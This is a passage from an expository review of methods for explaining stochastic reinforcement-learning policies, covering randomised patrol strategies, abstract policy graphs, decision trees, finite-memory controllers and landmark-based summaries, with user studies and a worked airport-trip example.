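Reporting only the most likely action usually does little harm when the agent is nearly certain of each choice. At 99% per choice, ten choices in a row all match the report about 90% of the time. But an unlikely action can still matter if the choice comes up often enough or the action is important. Lang and colleagues built a tool that maps patrol strategies, labels each move with its probability, and has a slider for hiding unlikely moves. In one strategy, hiding moves below 1% cut off all the outer rooms, because the only way to reach them had a probability of 0.1%. A guard who passes that exit 1,000 times has a 63% chance of taking it at least once, so someone who wants to know whether anyone ever checks the outer rooms needs to see the hidden move.

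The shortcut is also harmless when the alternatives are equally good for the reader, as with two identical security lanes. Routes A and B tie once the agent has added its penalty, but no traveller would call them the same. When the alternatives are close in value, an agent can list them and let the person choose. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) proposes this for medicine, where a doctor could choose between near-optimal treatments based on side effects or the patient's wishes, and reports better results in experiments with people. This wouldn't work for the two routes, because meeting the limit depends on how often the traveller picks each one.

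### How people read agents that randomise

There is little direct evidence on whether people realise that an agent with a stochastic policy may act differently each time it is in the same state. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, showed online workers ten videos of an agent moving through a set of rooms and asked them to predict what it would do from a new starting point. When asked whether the agent would reach its goal from a given state, people could answer only that it would succeed or fail, so their answers don't show whether they realised that the outcome could vary. Someone who assumes a fixed policy might treat one success from a given state as proof that the agent always succeeds there.

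*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) included an agent that chose every action with equal probability. A language model's summary described the agent's behaviour as "unstructured" and mentioned needless repetition, such as toggling a door several times, but did not identify the actions as random. In a study with 192 participants, people tried to match a summary to one of three short videos. For this agent, those who read the text did about as well as those who watched a video summary, and both groups did better than chance. But the agent never unlocked the door it was supposed to unlock, so it was probably easy to recognise. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would understand a sensible mixture like the one between the two routes.

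Most work on explanation doesn't address randomised policies. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), a user study, considers only agents that always take the same action in a given state. Saulières surveys more than 250 papers but doesn't sort them by whether their methods can handle randomised policies. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) built a method for both deterministic and randomised policies. They report that only one of the six earlier methods they compare covers randomised policies.

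Evidence on trust is weaker still. Pita and colleagues report very positive feedback from the airport police, but the police had asked for randomness and saw only finished schedules. No study seems to have compared how far people trust a randomised policy and a fixed one with the same average results, or tested whether explaining why a policy is randomised changes people's trust in it.

Lang and colleagues tried to show the randomness itself. Their tool displays 400 simulated guards as dots on a map. The guards all start in one room, and the user moves them forward step by step. The dots stay together where the patrol is fixed and scatter where it is random. The team tested the tool with only one expert, who was also an author of the paper. In an office building, he found a strategy that looked evenly spread when averaged over time. But when he followed one simulated guard, she returned to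 the same office three or four times and then walked the whole hallway without entering a room. He already knew that a guard without memory could behave like this, but still found it valuable to see.

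## Simplifying the structure of a policy

The patrol tool changed only how people saw a strategy. When a policy is too large to read, researchers can also try to make it smaller by merging states that the agent treats alike, rewriting the policy as a tree of yes-or-no questions, or giving the agent a simpler policy from the start.

If the agent keeps using its original policy, a simplified version may be wrong about what the agent will do. If the agent uses the simplified version instead, the description is accurate by definition, but the agent may do its job less well.

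### Merging states that the agent treats alike

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) automate the kind of merging that turns "on the express" and "on the regular train" into "on a train". They call the result an Abstract Policy Graph. Each node stands for a group of states and shows the action the agent takes there, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

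Their algorithm needs the policy, an estimate of each state's value (the average reward still to come under the policy) and a record of transitions (a state, the action taken and the state that followed). Developers usually have this record from training. The states must consist of yes-or-no features, such as "has the voucher", so developers have to convert other features to this form first.

1. It throws out every recorded transition in which the agent took an action that its current policy would not take, since the record may include earlier stages of training.
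2. It groups the remaining states by the action that the policy takes in them.
3. For each feature in each group, it calculates how much the value depends on that feature. This "importance" is d × √(p(1 − p)), where d is the difference in average value between states with the feature and states without it, and p is the share of states that have it.
4. It finds the highest importance in any group and splits that group by that feature. It then recalculates and splits again until no importance exceeds a chosen threshold.
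5. It counts how often the recorded transitions lead from each group to each of the others, and puts these shares on the arrows as probabilities.

The result is a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next node depends only on the current node. The splits also show which features matter in a given state. If a feature was not used to form the state's group, changing it does not affect how the agent treats that state.

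The airport policy is small enough to work through by hand, using cost-to-go in place of value. Grouping by action gives seven groups, and only "ride to downtown" contains more than one state. The cost-to-go is 115 minutes on the express and 150 on the regular train, and two rides in three are on the express. The importance of the feature "express" is therefore 35 × √(2/3 × 1/3), or about 16.5 minutes. With a threshold of 10 minutes, the algorithm separates the trains and returns the eight states of the original table. It keeps them together if the threshold is 20 minutes, so a traveller with a deadline doesn't learn that one of the trains is slow.

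Topin and Veloso chose value as the test because developers usually have it already and states with similar values probably lead to similar futures. But value is an average, so it can hide a difference that matters to the reader. Suppose one train always takes 60 minutes and another takes 50 or 70 with equal chances. Their averages are the same, so the algorithm would never use that feature to separate them. A traveller with 65 minutes would not find out that the second train might take too long.

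Topin and Veloso tried the method on an artificial factory task, in which an agent makes an item from parts that may require other parts. As they raised the number of items from 5 to 30, the number of possible states rose from 32 to more than a billion, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. Some nodes matched the rules of the task. In one small factory, a node covered every state in which the agent had parts 2 and 3, and the action there was to make item 1, which requires exactly those parts. An engineer could use a node like that to check that the agent has learned the right thing. Topin and Veloso measured the size and accuracy of the graphs but didn't test them on readers.

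### When merging makes a policy look random

A description that merges the two trains must show a single ride that takes 50 minutes with probability 2/3 and 85 minutes with probability 1/3. On the real trip, the traveller knows which it will be as soon as the train arrives, but the merged description leaves the duration uncertain during the ride. Someone already sitting on the regular train who consulted it would think the ride might still take 50 minutes.

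Abstract Policy Graphs have an error of this kind. When the states in a node have different chances of moving to another node, the graph gives the average chance, which may not be correct for any single state. Topin and Veloso measured the effect by using the graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. The predictions were consistently right in deterministic factories, but in stochastic ones they became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went.

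If a node contains states with different actions, the agent also seems to choose at random. Suppose a graph merges "no gate yet", where a traveller waits, and "gate known", where the traveller boards, into a single node, "checked in". An average trip has two waits and one boarding, so the node would be labelled "wait 2/3, board 1/3". This looks like a randomised policy, although the traveller's actual policy is deterministic.

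The merged node also allows trips that can't happen. In a Markov chain, the next step doesn't depend on how the traveller reached the current node, so the graph shows a 1/3 chance of boarding straight after check-in, although there is always at least one wait. The average time from check-in to the plane is still correct, at 35 minutes. But a reader who used the graph to calculate the chance of a trip longer than 150 minutes would get about 28% instead of 25%.

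Topin and Veloso avoid this second problem by first grouping states by action and by accepting only deterministic policies. They mention that one could average the action probabilities of a randomised policy in the same way as the transitions, but they did not build or test this.

### Graphs with labels and an adjustable size

*CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries; McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to randomised policies. The system records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, with the state, action and value at each step. A clustering algorithm then arranges the steps in a tree, in which each branch divides a group of similar steps into smaller groups. The reader can choose the size of the graph by cutting the tree near the top for a few large groups or lower down for many small ones.

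Readers who don't want to choose a height can let the system pick the one with the lowest total of three penalties. The first is for errors in the values that the graph's arrows imply, the second is for nodes that mix different actions, and the third is a fixed amount for every node.

CAPS also labels each node in words. The user supplies simple statements about the task, such as "at the bottom" or "moving right slowly", and marks which of them can't be true together. A statement goes into a node's label if it holds in more than a set share of the node's states. CAPS joins two statements with "and" if they tend to occur together and with "or" if they don't. An earlier method by Hayes and Shah used only statements that were true in every state of a group, so it sometimes produced no label. CAPS always produces one, but it can be vague. One label for a cart that balances a pole includes "cart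 is either moving left or right", which rules out very little.

The arrows in a CAPS graph show the share of each action in a node. If the policy is randomised, this share combines the agent's random choices with the effect of merging states into one node, and a reader can't separate the two. In the blackjack graph, for example, some nodes cover hands below 19 against a strong dealer card, where the agent usually stops but sometimes takes another card. The agent may choose at random on each of those hands, or it may always stop on some and always draw on others. Someone who wanted to copy the agent would need to know which. For randomised policies, CAPS already records how random the agent's choice is in each state, to highlight the nodes where the agent is surest of its action. It could therefore report the agent's randomness separately from the effect of merging.

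McCalmone and colleagues tested CAPS on five standard tasks: playing blackjack, walking along a cliff, balancing a pole on a cart, landing on the moon, and driving a car out of a valley. Only blackjack's environment involves chance. For each task they trained one agent with a deterministic policy and one with a randomised policy, and the CAPS graphs had similar fidelity for both. Their fidelity was also similar to or better than that of two earlier kinds of graph, except in the cliff task, where the agent's behaviour was so regular that an Abstract Policy Graph could record almost all of it.

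### What people understood from the graphs

McCalmone and colleagues ran a user study with the car in the valley. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the agent first rocks it back and forth to build up speed. Online workers saw a picture of the car and one of three kinds of graph, or no graph. Those with a graph picked the node that matched the picture. The researchers then told them the right node and asked whether the agent would next accelerate left, accelerate right or coast.

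| Graph shown | Answers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Abstract Policy Graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Earlier graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports that people interpreted the agent correctly 80% of the time with CAPS, compared with 10% for the next best graph. Those figures come from the 20 slowest answers for each kind of graph. Over all the answers, the figures are 70% and 16%.

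It's harder to say what caused the difference, because the study tested merging and labelling together. The CAPS graph had labels in words, while the Abstract Policy Graph had only numbered nodes. The labels probably accounted for most of the difference. Almost nobody could match a picture to a numbered node, but of the 36 people who found the right node in the CAPS graph, 32 also chose the right action. Recognising the state seems to have been the main obstacle, as it was for the people who confused colours in the grid study.

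People who had the Abstract Policy Graph were right 28% of the time, which is no better than guessing randomly among the three actions. People without a graph were right only 3% of the time, presumably because few people would expect the right action in these pictures. The researchers picked the three pictures by hand and used only one task, in an environment with no randomness. The study is good evidence that people can read a small labelled graph, but it does not test whether such graphs help people with branching outcomes.

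In a later version of CAPS, Liu and colleagues added two numbers to each node: the average number of steps left and the chance of failure. Students rated their confidence that they understood the agent, asked up to three "what if" questions, and rated it again. Confidence rose for 15 of 51 students in a grid task (29%) and 21 of 44 in the car task (48%). It fell for 10 students in the grid task and 8 in the car task. The abstract gives the share whose confidence rose as 68.2%, which matches neither result. The study had no comparison group. In the grid task, 80% of the students whose confidence rose could give the number of steps the agent needed, compared with 40% of those whose confidence fell, so the ratings were at least somewhat related to understanding.

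### Size and fidelity

A larger graph can separate more states, so it contains fewer errors. In McCalmone and colleagues' tests, both the errors in value and the mixing of actions fell as the number of nodes grew. After a certain point, extra nodes brought little improvement, and the system's score is meant to pick that size. The researchers also showed people CAPS graphs of several sizes and reported that the size picked by the score gave the best balance between people's accuracy and unmixed nodes. Few other studies have tested their choice of size with readers.

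Fidelity can be misleading because it counts every decision equally. An average airport trip involves eight decisions: the walk, taking a train, the ride, the shuttle, check-in, two waits and boarding. Suppose a summary merges the last two states and gives "wait", the most common action, for both. The summary matches the policy on seven of the eight decisions, a fidelity of 87.5%, but a traveller who followed it would never board the plane.

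Errors in rare states cause a milder form of the same problem. If an agent meets an emergency once in a thousand steps, a summary can be wrong about every emergency and still score 99.9%. A person approving the policy would want to know how serious the errors are as well as how often they occur. Cost-to-go could show this by giving the extra cost of taking the summary's action instead of the policy's. Replacing "board" with "wait" adds 15 minutes if the traveller makes the mistake once, and an unlimited delay if they always make it.

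### Rewriting the policy as a decision tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the state, arranged so that each answer leads to another question or to an action. A reader finds the next action by answering only the questions along one path. The depth of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path.

In the older approach, imitation, developers first train a neural network to do the task and then fit a tree to the network's choices. VIPER (2018) is the usual example. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a small tree can perform badly when it imitates a complex policy, because imitation makes poor use of the tree's few questions.

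A program called dtControl can instead convert a finished policy into a decision tree with perfect fidelity. It repeatedly chooses a question that separates states with different actions, until every path ends in a single action. The conversion took less than two seconds on each of the 21 problems in Andriushchenko and colleagues' main comparison, but the resulting tree can be very large. For one problem with a million states, dtControl produced a tree with about 393,000 questions, even after the researchers had removed the unreachable states and those with only one possible action.

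Trees save the most space when many states share an action. The airport policy has seven different actions, so any exact tree for it needs at least seven endpoints, while the table has only eight rows.

### Trees for agents with memory

An agent that sees only part of the state often needs to remember what it has seen. A finite-state controller can provide this memory by giving the agent a few modes. Each mode has an action table, which gives an action for each possible observation, and a transition table, which determines the next mode. A drawing of the modes looks simple because it omits these tables, which contain most of the policy.

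*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaces both kinds of table with decision trees. (A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state.) Its example is a mouse in a maze that can see only which ways are open to it, so many squares look the same. In the first mode, the mouse goes up whatever passage it is in and then left along the top corridor, until it reaches a square it can recognise. It then switches to the second mode and goes to the middle of the corridor and down to the cheese. In a vertical passage it therefore goes up in one mode and down in the other. The trees don't test whether the way up is open, so a reader can see at once that this doesn't affect the mouse's decisions.

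Converting the tables to trees doesn't change the agent's behaviour. On two sets of test problems, the trees for switching modes were on average 13.5 and 5.54 times smaller than the transition tables, while the trees for choosing actions were only 1.7 and 1.66 times smaller than the action tables. The transition tables shrink more because they have far more rows, since a transition can depend on both the current observation and the next one. These ratios compare table rows with tree nodes, so they don't translate directly into reading time.

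The full version of Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) includes an example that shows how much a reader can learn from a smaller description. A rover must cross a slippery six-by-six grid without running out of fuel. The original controller has 50 rows for actions and 555 for switching modes. From the trees, the researchers could read off complete rules for the first mode: go south, then east, then north to the wall, then west to the wall. They still had to work out for themselves that these rules mean "we are going in circles". The rover keeps returning to its starting corner to refuel until it happens to reach a second fuel station nearer the middle.

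Azeem and colleagues say that rules like these are not yet an intuitive explanation, and they call the trees a first technical step towards one. They use size as a stand-in for how easy a policy is to explain, but size is a rough guide at best, as Kendall and Oprea's two-state rules showed. Only the researchers themselves interpreted the trees. They did not get the same insight from the original tables, so the smaller form helped at least these experts.

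### Searching for a policy that fits a small tree

An exact conversion starts from one policy, but a problem may have several equally good policies, and some of them fit in much smaller trees. Andriushchenko and colleagues found cases in which one optimal policy needed a tree only two questions deep, while the optimal policy from a standard solver didn't fit in a tree five questions deep. In such cases, looking for a small tree before settling on a policy gives a simpler description without making the policy any worse.

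Their program, dtPAYNT, searches for the best policy among all trees up to a given depth. It begins with the whole set of these trees and computes the best policy in a larger class that includes them, ignoring the depth limit. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the set. Otherwise, it checks whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent the policy. If none can, it divides the set and repeats the process on each part.

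One of their examples is a robot in a maze where every move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring square. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth four. The best tree of depth two takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more. It gives poor directions in one corner but steers the robot away from it, so the poor directions rarely matter. A good small policy can avoid the states it handles badly, which a small description of another policy can't do.

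The savings on larger problems vary a lot. For a model of a communication protocol with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced dtControl's tree piece by piece, reducing it from 236 questions to 22 with a performance loss of about 1%. The same procedure only reduced another tree from 841 questions to 452. In a different maze, they found a tree 25 times smaller than dtControl's that reached only 76% of the best performance. On this scale, 0% is the performance of an agent that acts at random, so a loss of a few per cent may be trivial in one task and unacceptable in another.

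Some of the smallest trees rely on chance. If the tree gives an action that is not available in the current state, the agent picks an available one at random, so the tree needs no questions about availability. On the problem for which dtControl needed 393,000 questions, dtPAYNT found an optimal policy with none: take one particular action whenever it is available, and otherwise choose at random. This rule is quick to learn, but someone who knows it could still be unable to predict the agent's next move. The researchers acknowledge the randomness as a possible drawback for interpretation.

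The experiments measured size, performance and computing time, and did not test whether people understand a tree with 22 questions better than one with 236. They probably do, but a reader who has to approve the policy still needs to work out how often each path occurs and what follows from it, because the tree doesn't show either.

### Limiting the number of actions

Petrik and Luss, in *Interpretable Policies for Dynamic Product Recommendations*, simplify a policy by limiting what it can depend on. The developer divides the states into groups in advance, and the computer looks for the best policy that has the agent act the same way in every state within a group. With 50 groups, the policy can contain at most 50 different actions, even if there are millions of states. Topin and Veloso's algorithm instead finds groups in a policy that already exists.

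Petrik and Luss tested this in a simulation of a website that sells sailing holidays, based on data from 22,803 visits. In each scenario the site had 25 products and recommended one of them on each page. Each customer belonged to one of ten types with different tastes, but the site couldn't observe which. Under the restricted policy, the recommendation depended only on the product the customer was viewing, so the site's managers could read the policy as a list of 25 pairs.

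The researchers compared the result with the increase in sales that would be possible if the site knew every customer's type. The restricted policy achieved more than half of this increase on average, and between 46% and 75% in the ten scenarios they list. The restriction doesn't account for all of the shortfall, because a real site can't observe a customer's type. A more complicated policy could use the pages a customer had visited to estimate the type, but Petrik and Luss don't report how well one would do. We therefore don't know how much the restriction reduces sales compared with the best usable policy.

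They also compared the computed policy with the common practice of recommending whatever the typical visitor to a page is most likely to want. This practice achieved between 17% and 67% of the possible increase and beat the computed policy in one of the ten scenarios. The common rule also depends only on the product, so the best restricted policy can't be worse than it. The solver had therefore evidently not found the best policy for that scenario in the 50 minutes allowed. The problem is NP-hard, so finding the best policy would be even harder for larger websites.

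Forcing different states to share an action can also make randomising worthwhile. Petrik and Luss give the example of a customer who is not yet interested in anything and needs a good recommendation. Once the customer is looking at the right product, another good recommendation only distracts them, and they buy if the site suggests something irrelevant. If the policy has to treat both situations alike, it never makes a sale by always giving good recommendations or always giving irrelevant ones. Choosing between the two at random each time eventually produces the right sequence. The guard who can't remember which way she came has the same difficulty, except that here the developer has removed the information on purpose. Merging states in a graph, by contrast, adds randomness only to the description of the policy.

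### Limiting the number of branches

Limited contingency planning caps the number of branches in a plan. A branch is a point where the next action depends on what has happened, so each added branch lets the agent react to one more event.

The airport trip shows how such a limit can make a plan worse. The traveller rides downtown on either train, so only the gate announcement requires a branch. Without branches, the traveller has to decide in advance how many times to wait. Four waits are enough on 15 days in 16, but the traveller must sit through all four even if the announcement comes after the first. With one branch, the traveller can check after two waits, board if the gate is known, and otherwise wait twice more before trying to board.

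| Policy | Average minutes | Chance that there is still no gate when the traveller tries to board |
|---|---|---|
| No branches: wait four times, then board | 171⅔ | 1/16 |
| One branch: check after two waits | 149⅙ | 1/16 |
| Original: check after every wait | 141⅔ | 0 |

The first branch saves 22½ minutes on average. Checking after every wait saves only another 7½ minutes, but it also removes the risk of having no gate. A traveller who finds branches hard to follow might reasonably use only the first, if they can accept a 1/16 chance of failure.

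But the original rule, "Wait until they announce the gate, then board", is no harder to follow than the version with one branch. It is the shortest of the three descriptions and the best policy, even though it has an unlimited number of branches when written out as a plan. Limiting branches makes sense for separate contingencies, such as a lost bag or a cancelled shuttle. For repeated attempts at the same thing, a limit rules out the version that people would understand most easily.

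## Summarising a policy by the milestones it always passes

The airport traveller ends up downtown whichever train comes. In *TLdR*, Sreedharan and colleagues summarise a policy using points like downtown, where its branches rejoin, as milestones. The reader gets a short list of milestones that every successful trip passes. The method works for any policy, good or bad, so it is useful when the reader has to decide whether a policy is good enough.

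### Landmarks of a task and landmarks of a policy

A landmark is a fact that becomes true on every trace that reaches the goal. A task landmark must do so whatever policy the agent follows, while a policy landmark only has to do so on the traces that policy can produce. Every task landmark is therefore also a policy landmark, but a policy can have additional ones.

The airport policy has these landmarks, apart from the facts that are true at the start:

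1. at the city station
2. downtown
3. at the terminal
4. checked in
5. gate known
6. on the plane (the goal)

The summary leaves out both "on the express" and "on the regular train" because two trips in three use the express and the rest use the regular train.

All six are also landmarks of the task. The taxi is the only way to avoid the city station, and a traveller who takes it has no voucher left for the shuttle. If the taxi also accepted cards, the traveller could reach the plane without going through the city station. The station would then no longer be a landmark of the task, but it would still be a landmark of this policy, and the reader would learn from it that the policy goes by train.

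Unlike the airport landmarks, some landmarks can come in more than one order. Suppose the traveller also needs a document check, and goes first to whichever desk has the shorter queue. Checking in and the document check are then both landmarks that come before boarding, but either can come first. *TLdR* handles this with a partial order, a diagram whose arrows show only the orderings that hold on every successful trace. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) draw similar diagrams for teams of agents and report that the diagrams helped people answer questions about a team. However, each diagram is built from a single run, and the researchers suggest showing the most frequent diagram as a forecast, so a later run may not match it.

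Landmarks also divide a policy into subtasks, each of which ends when the next landmark becomes true. Sreedharan and colleagues show that an agent that takes its usual actions within each subtask has the same average cost as before, so the division changes only how the policy is described.

### Turning the policy into a planning problem

Anyone can find the landmarks of an eight-row policy by reading it. For larger policies, Sreedharan and colleagues use existing programs that find landmarks in deterministic planning problems, so they first convert the policy into such a problem. The new problem has the same start and goal, and one action for each reachable state:

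- The action's conditions are all the facts that are true in that state.
- Its effects are all the new facts that could become true when the agent follows the policy there, whatever chance decides.
- It never makes a fact false.

In the real trip, a wait brings the gate announcement half the time, but in the converted problem it always does. Taking a train at the city station there puts the traveller on the express and the regular train at once. That impossible result doesn't matter because nobody will carry out these plans. The program only looks for causal landmarks, which are facts that every plan needs as a condition for one of its actions.

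Every landmark it finds is a true landmark of the policy. The steps of any policy trace that reaches the goal also form a valid plan in the converted problem, because every fact that becomes true on the trace also becomes true there and stays true, so the conditions of the next action always hold. If the program reported a fact as necessary that is never true on this trace, there would be a contradiction. The conditions of each action in the plan are the facts of one state on the trace, so none of them includes the reported fact, and the plan works without it. A similar argument shows that the reported orderings are correct.

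The program can still miss landmarks, because the converted problem allows plans that the policy would never produce. Suppose the traveller reaches the terminal hall with a heavy bag, hands it in at the bag desk, returns to the hall and then goes through security. Every trace passes the bag desk. But the converted problem checks only which facts are true, so the action for "in the hall without a bag" requires only being in the hall. A traveller who still has the bag meets that condition, so some plans skip the bag desk and the program doesn't report the desk as a landmark.

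A complete search for landmarks requires a more detailed conversion, with a separate action for each possible result of each step. Each action also specifies which facts must be false beforehand and which become false afterwards. Every plan then corresponds to a trace of the policy, and Sreedharan and colleagues prove that every single-fact landmark of the policy is a causal landmark of the converted problem. They used the shorter conversion in their tests because they didn't need every landmark.

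Finding all landmarks is PSPACE-complete in general (Sreedharan et al., 2025), so no known method is fast on every problem. However, if the policy is already written out as a table, any one fact is simple to test. The fact is a landmark if removing every state in which it is true leaves no route from the start to the goal.

### How short the summaries are

Sreedharan and colleagues tested *TLdR* on standard problems from planning competitions held in 2006 and 2008. They used four problems from triangle tireworld and five from each of the other domains. The table gives averages, and the landmark counts leave out facts that belong to the start or the goal.

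| Domain | Reachable states | Policy landmarks | Task landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocksworld | 104.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Elevators | 13.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Tireworld | 13.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Triangle tireworld | 3,973 | 6.25 | 0 |

In triangle tireworld, a car that may get a flat tyre on any road has to cross a map where only some places have a spare. The task has no landmarks between the start and the goal, because the possible solutions have nothing in common there. A particular policy has about six landmarks, even though it covers thousands of states.

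The reduction can be this large because a landmark is a single fact that many states can share. The imagined trip with ten lasting chance events had 2,047 states. If each event happens at a place that every traveller passes, a list of those ten places applies to all 1,024 runs.

Landmarks can also reveal a policy's priorities. In one exploding blocksworld problem, the agent has to arrange ten blocks, and putting one down can cause an explosion that damages a block so that nothing can be built on it. The policy covers 362 states. The goal has five parts and doesn't specify their order, but the policy's landmarks show the order in which the agent will achieve them.

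But a reader may learn little from a short summary. The tireworld policies have fewer than two landmarks for almost 14 states, and a reader who learns one or two facts about a journey still knows little about how it will go. More branching usually means fewer landmarks, since fewer facts are common to every branch, so these summaries tend to be least informative for the policies that people find hardest to follow. In a nearly deterministic task, almost every step is a landmark of the policy, which makes the summary too long. For such tasks, Sreedharan and colleagues recommend starting with the task landmarks and adding the policy's own only if the reader wants more.

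### What people choose as subgoals

To find out whether people think of landmarks as subgoals, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 30 online workers for each of two scenarios, a trip to catch a flight and a package delivery. Participants read a description of the policy's branches, without probabilities or costs. From a list of 13 facts, they then chose the four they thought would make the best subgoals in a summary.

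The researchers excluded anyone who got either of two factual questions about the policy wrong, which left 41 people and 164 choices. Of these choices, 125 (76.2%) were landmarks. Six of the 13 facts were landmarks in the travel scenario and five in the delivery scenario, so random choices would have been landmarks between 38% and 46% of the time. The preference for landmarks was statistically significant in both scenarios.

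This is good evidence that people regard landmarks as suitable subgoals, but it doesn't show that a list of landmarks helps anyone predict what the agent will do or decide whether to approve the policy. The participants had also just read about the whole policy, whereas *TLdR*'s intended users would see only the summary. The 19 people who failed the factual questions may have been careless, or may have found even a simplified policy hard to read.

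Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested whether subgoals help people act. They had 105 people play a game in which a chef must deliver several meals on time. Some players received plain advice, such as "Chop the tomato." Others also saw which meal the step was for, as in "Chop the tomato for the salad meal." A third version listed every meal the step could contribute to. In some groups, about 15% of the advice was deliberately bad, recommending a step for a meal that could wait.

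Players who saw the subgoal rejected more of the bad advice, although the difference was significant in only one of the two games. In a final game without advice, they delivered meals with less delay than people who had received unreliable advice without subgoals. Knowing a step's purpose seems to have helped them judge it, and they also learned more about the task.

The result applies only partly to policy summaries. Das and colleagues defined the subgoals by hand, their planner assumed that each action had only one possible result, and players saw one step at a time. The study supports the general idea of organising behaviour by subgoals, but it did not test whether milestones help people understand a policy whose outcome depends on chance.

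### Milestones on the likeliest routes

*TLdR* needs a description of the task in terms of facts that are true or false. Many learned policies don't have one, for example when a neural network chooses moves from a picture of a game. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for milestones in the way the policy moves between states. Their method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), also accepts randomised policies. It groups states that the policy connects closely, and then picks the states through which the agent usually leaves each group:

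1. It finds the most likely path from every state to every other state under the policy. To do this, it gives a move with probability p a length of −log p, so that the shortest path is also the most likely one.
2. It represents each state as a point, so that states connected by likely paths are close together.
3. It assigns each state to the group with the lowest value of d² − η × C. Here d is the distance from the state to the centre of the group, C is the number of most likely paths out of the group that pass through the state, and η sets the weight of the second term. It then recalculates the centres and repeats until the groups settle.
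4. In each group, it picks "strategic states" one at a time, preferring states with a high C that are far from those it has already picked. It stops when another state would add little. In the group that contains the goal, the goal is the only strategic state.

Luss and colleagues prove that a given state adds less to the score in step 4 when the method has already picked more states. Picking the best state each time works well for such scores. In large problems, SSX considers only the states within a few moves of the current one, so it explains what the agent will do next rather than the whole policy.

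The airport trip shows how this differs from finding landmarks. Suppose SSX puts the five states up to and including "downtown" in one group and the four from "at the terminal" to "on the plane" in another. C then counts the most likely paths from the first group to the second.

| State | C |
|---|---|
| Downtown | 16 |
| On the express | 8 |
| At the city station | 4 |
| On the regular train | 0 |

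Every path from the four earlier states to the four later ones goes through downtown, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. The express is on the most likely paths from home and from the city station, which gives 2 × 4 = 8. The regular train gets zero because it is never on the most likely path from another state.

Downtown ranks first and is also a landmark. But the express scores twice as high as the city station, even though every traveller passes the station and a third never board an express. A strategic state can therefore be a milestone that the agent often misses. The advantage is that SSX can describe the usual route even when the successful traces have no fact in common.

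The groups can look natural. In a grid of four rooms connected by doors, SSX recovered the rooms almost exactly and picked the doors as strategic states. VIPER grouped the same squares by the agent's next move, and its groups were scattered across the rooms. Strategic states are places the agent is heading for, so they differ from states where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as a square next to an enemy.

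Luss and colleagues tested SSX on a small version of Pac-Man, with one agent trained to eat food and another to hunt the ghost. Participants with technical backgrounds saw explanations from SSX and from VIPER, whose rules the researchers had drawn as pictures, and guessed which agent each explanation described. After removing five likely duplicates, the researchers had 32 responses. Participants identified the agent correctly significantly more often with SSX (p = 0.01). They answered "unclear" for fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations and more than 25% of the VIPER explanations.

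Telling two known aims apart is much easier than predicting an agent's next move or judging its chances. The ghost moves at random, so each agent's games could go many ways, but the question didn't test whether people understood this. The format may also have helped SSX, because it showed complete game boards, while the VIPER pictures showed rules and separate maps of where each piece might be.

The ghost's movements also affect the milestones. When the researchers removed three pieces of food from the starting board, Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state changed by an average of 0.63 squares, and the ghost's by 1.61. A reader shown such a board as a milestone should focus on Pac-Man's position, because the ghost's is partly due to chance.

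### Failures, odds and delays

A landmark has to hold only on traces that reach the goal, so a list of landmarks doesn't describe what happens on traces that fail. This omission is harmless if the policy is certain to reach the goal, as *TLdR* mostly assumes. But the method needs only one successful trace, and Sreedharan and colleagues dropped that assumption in their benchmarks because some problems had dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

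Suppose the traveller waits for the gate announcement only once, then tries to board and gives up if there is still no gate. This policy fails half the time. Every successful trip still passes the city station, downtown, the terminal, check-in and the gate announcement, so it has the same summary as the original policy, which never fails.

A failure can even make the summary more detailed. Suppose the policy is to go home whenever a regular train comes. Everyone who reaches the plane has now taken the express, so "on the express" becomes a seventh landmark. The reader might well take the more specific list as a sign of a more predictable trip, although the policy fails one day in three.

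A person can also go wrong by treating milestones as instructions. In *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025) use landmarks to help an agent plan in stochastic tasks, and they warn that reaching one landmark can put later ones out of reach. The taxi does this by using up the voucher. Their planner therefore weighs progress towards the next landmark against progress towards the final goal. A traveller with only the list can't do that, and may see the city station as an unnecessary stop on the way downtown.

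The traveller would know to keep the voucher until the shuttle if the summary included the milestone "downtown with the voucher". The definition in *TLdR* allows combinations like this, but the program looks only for single facts. "Has the voucher" is a landmark too, but only because it is true at the start, so the traveller couldn't tell from it that they need to keep the voucher.

Early milestones can also make the whole trip look better than it is. Sreedharan and colleagues, who later used landmarks to shorten explanations, prove that the best policy for reaching a landmark is at least as likely to succeed as the best policy for reaching the goal, and that its expected cost is no higher. An assistant could correct this by giving the probability of reaching each milestone. For the policy of going home when a regular train comes, these would be 100% for the city station and 67% for every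 milestone after it, which would show where the policy fails.

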